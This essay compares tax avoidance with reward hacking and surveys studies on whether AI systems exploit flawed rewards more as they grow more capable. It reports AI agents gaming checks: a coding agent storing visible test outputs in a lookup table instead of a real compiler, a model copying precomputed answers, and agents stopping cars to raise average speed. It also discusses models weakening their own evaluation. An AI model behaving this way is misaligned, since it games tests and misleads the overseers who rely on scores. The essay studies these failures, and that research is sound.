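# Does exploitation of specification gaps grow with the optimizer's skill? Evidence from tax avoidance

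## Tax codes and reward functions as incomplete specifications

A tax code is a set of rules for calculating how much tax a person or company owes. The rules have to use facts that a tax office can check, such as the date of a payment, the price on an invoice or the country where a company reports its profit. The legislature's reasons for a rule are usually broader and harder to check, so a taxpayer can sometimes qualify for a lower bill in a way the legislators did not intend.

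Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a program called the reward function scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The program can score only what it can measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of open questions in AI safety, describes formal rewards as an attempt to capture "the designer's informal intent", and a solution can satisfy the reward literally while missing that intent.

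The *proxy objective* is the measurable target that earns the reward or the lower tax bill. The *true objective* is what the rule's designer wanted, and the proxy captures only part of it. A *specification gap* is a case in which satisfying the proxy does not serve the true objective. When an AI system scores well by means that defeat the reward's purpose, researchers call it *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

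Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have made two claims about these gaps. The *growth claim* is that more capable optimizers (anything that searches for ways to score well) exploit a given gap more. The *discontinuity claim* is that exploitation jumps at some level of capability rather than rising smoothly. Tax is a good place to test both claims because companies of very different ability face the same statute and leave financial records.

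*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a simple AI example. The true objective was for a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the designers rewarded a proxy, the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down where it lay, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

In late 2017, the United States Congress capped the property tax that people could deduct from their taxable income, starting in 2018. Some taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 property tax before the end of 2017, as Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, describes in *Hacking the Tax Code*. The proxy was the date of payment, and the true objective, as far as anyone can tell, was a smaller deduction for 2018's property tax. In the last days of December, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority,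 issued a ruling under which most of these prepayments did not count.

Better drafting can close either of these gaps, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed why some gap nearly always remains. A policy is a complete rule for how to act, and they call a proxy reward *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise its expected total while lowering the expected total of the true reward. When an agent may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward gives an agent nothing to aim at. The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy is possible in all other cases, but whether an actual optimizer will find it can depend on the optimizer's skill.

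### Avoidance, evasion and planning

*Tax evasion* is illegal. The glossary to *No safe havens 2019* (2019), a British government strategy paper, defines it as deliberately failing to declare or account for what one owes. *Tax avoidance* uses arrangements that comply, or arguably comply, with the letter of the law. *Avoidance Handling Process*, an internal manual of the UK tax authority, HMRC, describes it as bending the rules for an advantage "that Parliament never intended", often through artificial transactions with little other purpose. The manual distinguishes avoidance from tax planning, which means using a relief as Parliament intended. For example, someone who pays into a pension scheme to get the tax relief on pension saving is tax planning.

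Evasion breaks the letter of the law, and planning respects both its letter and its purpose. Avoidance falls between the two and is the category that resembles reward hacking. The definition includes "arguably" because much avoidance fails when challenged. *No safe havens 2019* warns that most schemes "simply do not work", and Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, says that HMRC wins almost all of its challenges.

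Advisers sell some tax avoidance as *tax shelters*, which are packaged arrangements whose main result is a tax saving. Legislatures and courts have responded with the *purpose test*, a rule that denies a tax benefit when an arrangement has no substantial purpose besides that benefit.

### How an invoice moves profit

Multinational companies can also move reported profit, but not the activity that earned it, to a country with a lower tax rate. This is called *profit shifting*. As Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning*, each country taxes the affiliates on its territory as if they were separate businesses, so a subsidiary in a high-tax country can buy services at an inflated price from a sister company in a low-tax one. The price that one part of a company charges another is the *transfer price*.

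A hypothetical corporate group has two affiliates. A pays tax at 25% and B at 10%. A earns $10 million before it pays B for a year of management advice. The advice costs B $1 million to provide, and an outside firm would have charged A $1 million for it.

| | B invoices $1 million | B invoices $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A's taxable profit | $9 million | $5 million |
| A's tax at 25% | $2.25 million | $1.25 million |
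| B's taxable profit | $0 | $4 million |
| B's tax at 10% | $0 | $0.4 million |
| Tax for the whole group | $2.25 million | $1.65 million |

The larger invoice saves $600,000 in tax, which is the $4 million of moved profit times the 15-point difference in rates. Either way, the group receives the same advice and earns $9 million before tax.

Most countries try to prevent this with the *arm's length principle*, which requires affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. Bustos and colleagues explain that the principle is hard to apply because many of the things affiliates sell each other, such as the right to use a patent, are never sold between unrelated companies and so have no market price. In the example, billing for advice that B never gave would be evasion. An auditor who looked closely would probably reject an invoice for $5 million. But if nobody can say whether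 the advice was worth $1 million or $1.5 million, the group can charge the higher figure, save $75,000 and reasonably defend the price.

Outside researchers rarely see a company's invoices or the arguments behind them, so they look for the effects of tax in total payments. In Chilean data from before a 2011 reform, Bustos and colleagues found that when the tax rate in a foreign country fell by one percentage point, Chilean companies' payments to affiliates there rose by 4.5 to 4.9% relative to their payments to unrelated firms. Payments to unrelated firms did not respond to the tax rate. This is good evidence that tax drives some of the payments to affiliates, although, as Bustos and colleagues note, it cannot separate legal tax planning from illegal manipulation.

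### What a low effective tax rate shows

The *effective tax rate* is the tax a company pays or reports, divided by its profit. In the invented group, it falls from 25% to about 18% when B sends the larger invoice. Many studies of avoidance use this rate because companies publish the figures needed to calculate it, and a low rate is easy to read as a sign of exploitation.

A low tax bill is often not the result of exploiting a gap in the tax code. The US Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Income Tax* (2022) put the average effective rate of large profitable American corporations at 16% in 2014 and 9% in 2018, while the top statutory rate fell from 35% to 21%. On average, a quarter of those corporations owed no federal income tax in a given year. A profitable company can owe nothing because the law lets it deduct past losses from new profit, or because it earned credits that Congress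 created on purpose.

For 2025, Meta reported $79 billion of US profit and a federal tax rate of 3.5%, against a statutory rate of 21%. Gardner (2026), in *Meta's Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low*, puts the shortfall at $13.7 billion and lists the main causes: $5 billion from accelerated depreciation (writing off equipment and buildings early), $4.3 billion from stock options and $3.9 billion from research breaks. These add up to $13.2 billion, and all three are provisions of enacted law. Congress means to favor research in particular. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, the tax code treats it so generously that the net effect is a subsidy. The $2.8 billion of "uncertain" benefits in the same accounts is a better place to look for exploitation. Meta took these on its tax return but could not count them in its financial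 report because, in Gardner's reading, it expects the authorities to reject them.

Gardner works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group critical of such breaks. Its tracker, *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, counts any profitable US company with a federal rate below 21% as avoiding tax, which gave 596 companies for 2025. That definition is workable for arguing about how much revenue the breaks cost, but the count is far too high as a measure of how many companies exploit specification gaps, because it includes every company that built a factory and took the deduction Congress offered.

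A company can also be skilled at avoiding tax and still have a high effective rate. Markle and Shackelford compared 9,022 multinationals from 87 countries, and the summary in NBER's *Effective Tax Rates of Multinational Firms* reports that headquarters location was critical to a company's total tax burden. Japanese and American companies paid considerably more than those from lower-tax countries, so a skilled avoider in Japan may well have a higher rate than an unskilled one elsewhere. Schwab, Stomberg and Xia (2022), in *What Determines Effective Tax Rates?*, object on similar grounds to the common practice of treating the lowest rates as evidence of the most avoidance.

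### Loopholes as vulnerabilities

Schneier compares tax law with software. The tax code takes a year's financial information as input and produces a tax bill as output, and like other code it has bugs. A typing error in the 2017 tax act classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could profit from that bug. A flaw that someone can use is a *vulnerability*, or in tax a loophole, and an *exploit* is the avoidance strategy that uses it. Schneier likens the attorneys and accountants who read the code line by line for loopholes to black-hat researchers, the computer security term for people who hunt for flaws in order to attack. A later essay, *Everything Is Hackable* (2023), defines a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, a definition that also covers reward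 hacking.

AI researchers have compared reward hacking to the use of legal loopholes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the word "loophole" for reward hacking because both are "technically legal violations of the spirit of the law". It adds that calling this "hacking" or "gaming" unfairly blames an agent that has correctly optimized a flawed target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward-hacking AI to a corporation whose reward is profit and whose large team of lawyers finds legal ways around tax. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues observe that regulations, like reward functions, set measurable thresholds but only partly specify the intent. They then train language models against simulated regulations.

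| Tax law | AI training |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Designer |
| Statute | Reward function |
| Taxpayer, with advisers | Optimizer |
| Loophole | Specification gap |
| Avoidance | Reward hacking |
| Audit | Evaluation of what the system did |
| Lobbying for a favorable rule | Reward tampering |

The last row comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Reward tampering means taking control of the mechanism that gives the reward, which is similar to a corporation influencing how tax law is written. Schneier likewise treats a tax break that lobbyists had inserted into the 2017 act as a hack of the legislative process, not of the tax code. The analogy is loose in places, most obviously because training shapes an AI system from the start, whereas a tax law applies to companies that already exist.

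*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits an environment with too few constraints, where the scoring may be sensible but a glitch lets the agent bypass the task. The Lego arm exploited a flawed reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead exploited its simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The distinction also applies well to tax. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a structure that companies such as Google and Apple used to avoid US tax, is closer to the robot's exploit because it depended on how the laws of several countries interacted. A legislature could therefore draft its own statute carefully and still leave the gap open.

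### Whose intent?

All of this assumes that there is a true objective to compare the proxy with. There plainly was one for the Lego arm, but it is often unclear whether a statute has one, because hundreds of people voted for the text for different reasons, and some of them wanted the loophole.

HMRC's test for avoidance depends on what Parliament intended. In a 2015 consultation, quoted in Richard Murphy's Tax Research UK blog post *HMRC and I are singing from a hymn sheet* (2015), HMRC proposed to determine this by purposive construction, which means reading the law's words in light of its apparent aim. Chas Roy-Chowdhury, head of taxation at the accountants' body ACCA, thought this dangerous, telling Accountancy Age in *Avoidance is not evasion* that "nobody can really know what Parliament intended". In practice, judges settle the matter, and Tax Journal's *Tolley tax avoidance fact sheet*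 notes that advisers work from the courts' interpretation of the law, not from Parliament's intention alone. It also concedes that deciding what counts as avoidance can be subjective.

An American dispute shows that the problem goes beyond missing information. Congress created a 15% minimum tax for companies with at least $1 billion in annual profit. A later Congress passed a retroactive tax break for research that was large enough to push some companies into the minimum tax, and the IRS issued guidance to relieve them. According to Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction*, a manufacturers' association praised the guidance as a boost to research, while Democrats replied that the minimum tax had been "working as intended" when it limited the break. Each side can point to a statute, so which companies were exploiting a gap depends on which Congress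 one treats as the designer.

The intent behind a tax rule can also change after the rule is written. Schneier observes that many loopholes stay open until they become normal practice, and that the IRS or Congress sometimes makes them legal after the fact. Researchers studying tax avoidance therefore have to infer the true objective, usually from a rule's wording and history or from transactions that make no sense without the tax saving. AI researchers often have an easier task because they write down both the proxy and the true reward before the experiment.

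### Signs of sophistication

Testing whether exploitation grows with skill also requires a way to measure skill. *Sophistication* means an optimizer's ability to find and carry out strategies, as distinct from how much it stands to gain from them and how willing it is to use them. Tax returns don't report sophistication, so researchers use a company's size, its outside advisers or its in-house tax staff as a proxy.

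Of these measures of skill, company size is the easiest to observe and probably the worst. A large company saves more dollars than a small one from the same strategy, so it has more reason to pay the fixed cost of setting the strategy up, even if its people are no more skilled. It also attracts more attention from tax authorities. And larger companies do not always face lower tax burdens. *What determines corporate tax payments in developing countries?* (Fuest, Maffini and Riedel) examined about 183,000 firms in 18 developing and emerging economies and found heavier tax burdens on the larger ones.

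The use of outside advisers is a more direct sign of expertise, since they sell it. But the consultants whom Bustos and colleagues interviewed in Chile sold help with compliance as well as tax planning. Companies usually came for the compliance work, and the consultants found opportunities for planning while organizing their clients' internal transactions, then sold the planning as an extra. A large bill from an accounting firm may therefore reflect skilled tax planning or only a lot of compliance work. Many datasets also do not record advisers. Chilean tax filings, unlike American ones, do not show whether an outside professional helped prepare them.

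In-house tax staff have the same two jobs, and a company with subsidiaries in forty countries needs a tax department just to file its returns. A company that has already decided to cut its tax bill will also hire people who know how to do it, so the size of its department then measures its willingness to cut taxes at least as much as its skill.

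## The claim that stronger AI systems exploit proxies more, and suddenly

Skill is hard to isolate in companies, but AI researchers can vary it more directly. They train the same kind of system in several sizes, or for different lengths of time, and give every version the same flawed reward.

In the Fudan University survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take it as fact that stronger AI systems exploit proxies more, and set out to explain why. They describe an escalation in which models first exaggerate superficial features that earn high scores, such as length, then fabricate reasoning and exploit the biases of whatever scores them, and finally tamper with the tests or tools themselves.

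The claim that exploitation rises suddenly is separate from the claim that it grows with capability, since it could grow steadily. A sudden rise matters for safety because tests of weaker systems might not reveal it, whereas they would reveal a steady one. Researchers often add that performance on the true objective falls as capability rises. This doesn't follow from growth in exploitation either, because a more capable system might exploit a gap more and still deliver more of what its designer wanted.

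The growth claim predicts that among companies with the same rules, the same amount to save and the same willingness to avoid tax, the more sophisticated ones avoid more. The discontinuity claim predicts that companies just above some level of sophistication avoid a lot of tax, while those just below it avoid little. A sudden rise in avoidance over time would be weaker evidence, because a change in the law can cause one without any change in skill.

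Testing whether the true objective falls requires a measure of what the legislature wanted. If it wanted revenue, the objective falls almost by definition, since each dollar of tax a company avoids is a dollar the treasury does not receive. The claim could be false for provisions meant to change behavior, because a skilled company might relabel routine work as research to get a research credit and also do more real research in response to the credit.

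### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of all three claims. They wrote nine flawed proxies, each paired with a true reward, for four simulations: cars on a highway network, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxy alone and scored them on the true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

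| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger models? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
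| COVID-19 | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them it fell sharply at some model size. Pan and colleagues call these sharp drops phase transitions and usually found that the agent had switched strategies at the same point.

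The clearest example is a highway merge. An agent controls a car on the on-ramp, and simulated human drivers fill the highway. The designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Smaller models let the car merge, which slows the traffic slightly. Larger models stop the car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to brake.

Some invented numbers show why this increases the reward. Suppose 20 cars each have one kilometer to drive. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 20 meters per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 meters per second and arrive in 40 seconds, but the ramp car is still waiting when the simulation ends after ten minutes. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75 meters per second, but it also raises the average commute from 50 to 68 seconds.

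In one of the harmless cases, the proxy rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents exploited the gap between the two rewards by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, but greater capability did not generally lower the true reward.

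The result can also depend on which capability the researchers vary. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as models grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, and gave COVID-19 agents better information through more widespread testing. The true reward fell in both cases, though only slightly for COVID-19. The proxy reward barely changed, so it is hard to call this better exploitation of the proxy.

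These results support the claim that exploitation grows with capability for some proxies. The evidence for sudden jumps is narrower than four cases suggest, because three of them came from the traffic simulator. Two of the five losses also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger COVID-19 models imposed social distancing earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before many people were visibly ill. The larger insulin models reduced the patient's risk more but used more insulin, a trade-off many patients would want.

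*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of sudden shifts. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners, and a reward is a direction in that space. The best policy is the corner farthest in the reward's direction. A small change in that direction usually leaves the same corner farthest out, but past a critical angle a different corner is farthest and the best policy changes abruptly.

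The angle in this account measures how far the proxy departs from the true reward, not how capable the agent is. The geometry therefore explains why a small change in a rule can transform behavior, but it gives less support to the idea that a small gain in skill can do the same. In the paper's experiments on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased in 19.3% of cases.

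### Overoptimization without a jump

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against this proxy for human preferences. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices and used them as the proxies.

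Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. If *d* is the square root of that divergence and *R* is the gain in the gold score, these formulas fit the results:

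- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α is how well optimization pays off at the start, and β is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, it falls gradually, without a jump, while the proxy score keeps rising. β also shrinks smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

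Exploitation grew with the amount of optimization but not with the size of the language model. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. In tax, more optimization is like spending more hours on planning, and a larger model is like hiring better planners.

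Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two model sizes provide little evidence. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the smooth curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more than larger ones on simple features such as answer length, which is the opposite of what the growth claim predicts. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports the claim about the true objective. Training agents directly on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes lowered it.

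### Stronger models with smaller gaps

Two studies from 2026 count against the simple version of the growth claim. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, each checking a single feature. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. The study measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

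Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between the two pass rates shrank as general ability rose, though it never reached zero. Zhao and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

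The most blatant exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a task to build a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected for the score on visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

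Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, which may only mean that it was not good enough to build the whole system. SpecBench's gap therefore reflects both exploitation and incompetence, and incompetence declines as models improve. The result is good evidence that stronger models write better software at the same visible score, but much weaker evidence that they are less inclined or less able to exploit gaps in the specification.

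In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared model sizes more cleanly, within the single Qwen3-VL family, which takes images as well as text. The task was to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse dangerous ones. A crude reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusal. A much larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking.

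| Parameters | Hacking rate under the crude reward |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Larger models and a better reward both helped, but neither was enough alone. Increasing model size hardly helped beyond 8 billion parameters, and even at 32 billion, 54.9% of responses were worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. A reward that also compared responses with reference answers cut the hacking rate at that size to 11.9% and raised average quality.

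The benefit of scale also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalized every other response. Under DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. Under RLOO, it stayed at 67 to 68%, and the share of harmless questions on which training worsened the response rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

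### Rate, severity and subtlety

Other 2026 studies do find more exploitation by stronger models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts, and used action logs to count how often they took shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3.

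The apparent growth with capability does not hold across companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut, although it completed about as many of the tasks as o3 (88.5% versus 87.9%). Two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training had exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, although their success rates were only a few points apart. The model with the higher rate used reinforcement learning from the start of its later training, while the other learned mainly from examples. Thaman notes that the two models differ in their whole later training, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Still, the differences in exploit rates seem to come more from the tendencies the models learned in training than from their skill.

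Task difficulty also affects the exploit rate. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder without changing the shortcuts, the rate rose in all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models and also found that hacking rose with difficulty in most models and settings. This may explain part of the conflict between the studies. A given task is easier for a stronger model, so the model has less to gain from cheating on it, but that advantage may disappear once people give it harder tasks.

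Thaman also found that when models had to complete several steps in a row, the exploit rate rose sharply at five steps. The models had not changed, but the fifth step was the first whose result they could not check for themselves. A sudden rise in exploitation can therefore come from the structure of a task, without the models crossing a threshold in capability.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, give some support for the claim that stronger AI systems exploit proxies more. They trained coding models on a proxy with three known loopholes. During training, a 14-billion-parameter model's proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while its true pass rate peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of its solutions were hacks. They also observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about how to satisfy the proxy, though that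 is not the same as hacking more.

The 14-billion-parameter model began sustained hacking late, around training step 164, but developed the abilities behind it earlier. It could predict what the tests would accept by step 47 and describe how to exploit them by step 103. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive checks, so step 164 marks a point in a steep rise rather than an instant change. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have had much less warning than one who also asked the model about the tests.

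These studies measure different things. Thaman, Yao and Beigi and their colleagues report how often exploitation happens. Pan and colleagues report how much it reduces true reward, and SpecBench's gap also measures severity. A stronger system could exploit less often but do more damage each time, so the two kinds of result could point in opposite directions and both be right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, warns against pooling rates from different tests and declines to infer a general effect of scale from them.

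None of the studies measures how subtle the exploits are. Thaman's rules detect known kinds of exploit, so the reported rates are lower bounds. The judge in the multimodal study can count only the exploits it recognizes. If stronger models hide their exploits better, the measured rate could fall while the real one rises. Tax authorities face the same problem when they count the schemes they have caught.

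### A threshold from contract theory

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue for a threshold on theoretical grounds. They treat the designer and the AI system like an employer and a worker with an incomplete contract, which cannot specify everything the employer wants. Their argument has five premises:

1. The quality of the work has several dimensions, *N* in all.
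2. The evaluation covers only *K* of them, and *K* is less than *N*.
3. The system's behavior responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort, *B*, to divide among the dimensions.
5. Each new tool adds dimensions of its own and more for its combinations with other tools.

Wang and Huang also assume that the system gives an evaluated dimension the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unevaluated one the weight (1 − λ)*w*. *w* is how much the designer values the dimension, *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behavior. Unevaluated dimensions therefore get the lowest weight relative to their value. Wang and Huang use this and diminishing returns to effort to prove that the system puts too little effort into those dimensions. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers similarly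 shift effort toward tasks their employer can measure.

This makes some distortion inevitable, but it does not show that exploitation grows with the system's strength. In this model, a system with a larger *B* puts more effort into every dimension, including the unevaluated ones. The designer gets less than the ideal but more than a weaker system would deliver.

The fifth premise is closer to a growth claim. With *T* tools, the number of dimensions *N* is at least *T* + *sT*(*T* − 1)/2, where *s* is the share of tool pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools at least 210. The evaluated share of dimensions shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

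Wang and Huang's model does not support their final conclusion that hacking gets worse without bound. If nobody evaluated the system, every dimension would have the weight (1 − λ)*w*, and the system would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted, so less coverage cannot always mean more distortion. More tools also create new gaps, whereas the growth claim is about greater exploitation of a given gap.

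Wang and Huang present the capability threshold only as a conjecture. It further assumes that evaluation covers no more, and perhaps less, as *B* grows, because complex work is harder to assess. It also assumes that the system can put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. When *B* is small, real work yields so much that the system puts no effort into weakening the evaluation. They conjecture that, as the returns to real work diminish, there is a level *B*\* above which weakening the evaluation yields more. They also conjecture that just above *B*\* the designer may get worse results from a more capable system, which they call a capability trap.

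They have not proved that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation rises steadily with *B*, so there may be no single threshold. Even if there is one, it only marks where manipulation starts. The amount of manipulation could grow gradually from zero, unless something such as a fixed cost of starting makes it jump.

In tax, *B*\* would be the level of resources at which a company starts to pay for structures that auditors cannot follow, in addition to using gaps in the rules. To find such a threshold, researchers would have to measure how opaque companies make their affairs, as well as how little tax they pay.

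## Why smooth gains in skill can produce sudden avoidance

A fixed cost of starting can turn a gradual gain in skill into a jump in exploitation, as happens in a simple economic model of profit shifting.

Suppose a company earns a profit *P* in a country where the tax rate is *d* higher than in a tax haven, meaning a country with little or no tax on foreign companies' profits. If the company moves an amount *s* of its profit to the haven, it saves *ds* in tax. It also pays two kinds of cost:

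- a variable cost of *cs*²/(2*P*), for documenting prices, arguing with auditors and risking penalties
- a fixed cost *F*, for setting up the haven subsidiary and designing the structure, which is the same however much profit the company moves

The variable cost grows with the square of *s* because invoices get harder to defend as they become more inflated. Moving one more dollar costs *cs*/*P*, so the first dollar costs almost nothing to move and the last dollar of the company's profit costs *c* dollars.

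The company gains most by moving profit until moving another dollar would cost as much as it saves. That happens when *cs*/*P* = *d*, so the best amount to move is *s* = *dP*/*c*. Substituting this into *ds* − *cs*²/(2*P*) − *F* gives a net gain of *d*²*P*/(2*c*) − *F*. Profit shifting therefore pays only if *P* is above 2*cF*/*d*².

A company cannot move more profit than it earned, so *s* can never exceed *P*. It reaches *P* when *c* falls to *d*. For any lower *c*, the company moves all its profit and gains (*d* − *c*/2)*P* − *F*.

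### One company, improving gradually

The two tax rates in the earlier invoice example differ by 15 points, so *d* = 0.15. If *c* = 0.3 and *F* = $1 million, the threshold is about $26.7 million of profit. Companies below it move nothing, and those above it move half their profit. A company right at the threshold would save $2 million in tax by moving $13.3 million, but variable and fixed costs of $1 million each would cancel the saving.

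If *c* halves to 0.15, the threshold also halves, to about $13.3 million. The last dollar of profit now costs 15 cents to move and saves 15 cents in tax, so moving all the profit becomes optimal.

The next table follows a single company with $20 million of profit as its *c* falls and everything else stays the same.

| *c* | Best share to move, if it starts | Net gain from starting | Profit it moves |
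|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | −$250,000 | $0 |
| 0.25 | 60% | −$100,000 | $0 |
| 0.23 | 65% | −$22,000 | $0 |
| 0.22 | 68% | $23,000 | $13.6 million |
| 0.20 | 75% | $125,000 | $15 million |
| 0.15 | 100% | $500,000 | $20 million |

The net gain passes smoothly through zero at *c* = 0.225, but at that point the profit moved jumps from nothing to $13.3 million. The jump equals 2*F*/*d* as long as the company moves less than all of its profit, so without a fixed cost there would be no jump. Companies of every size would then move the share *d*/*c*, which would rise smoothly as *c* fell.

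Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically how a small change in the proxy can abruptly change the best policy. In the fixed-cost model, a small gain in skill is enough to cause such a change, even though the proxy (the tax code) stays the same.

### Skill and stakes

Skill enters the model through *c* and *F*. Good tax lawyers can make a given transfer price easier to defend, which lowers *c*, and can set up a structure in fewer hours, which lowers *F*. The stakes enter through *P* and the rate gap *d*.

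A larger *P* and a lower *c* have the same effect on the decision to start, so size alone cannot show the effect of skill. A company with $40 million of profit and a *c* of 0.3 moves $20 million and gains $1.5 million before the fixed cost. A company with half the profit and a *c* of 0.15, which makes it twice as good at shifting profit, moves and gains the same amounts.

The share of profit moved would distinguish the two companies, since the larger one moves half and the smaller one moves all. But to calculate that share, researchers need to know the profit before any shifting, and they usually see only what the company reports afterwards. Gumpert, Hines and Schnitzer (2011) had this problem with German data in *The Use of Tax Havens in Exemption Regimes* and had to use other measures of each affiliate's profitability.

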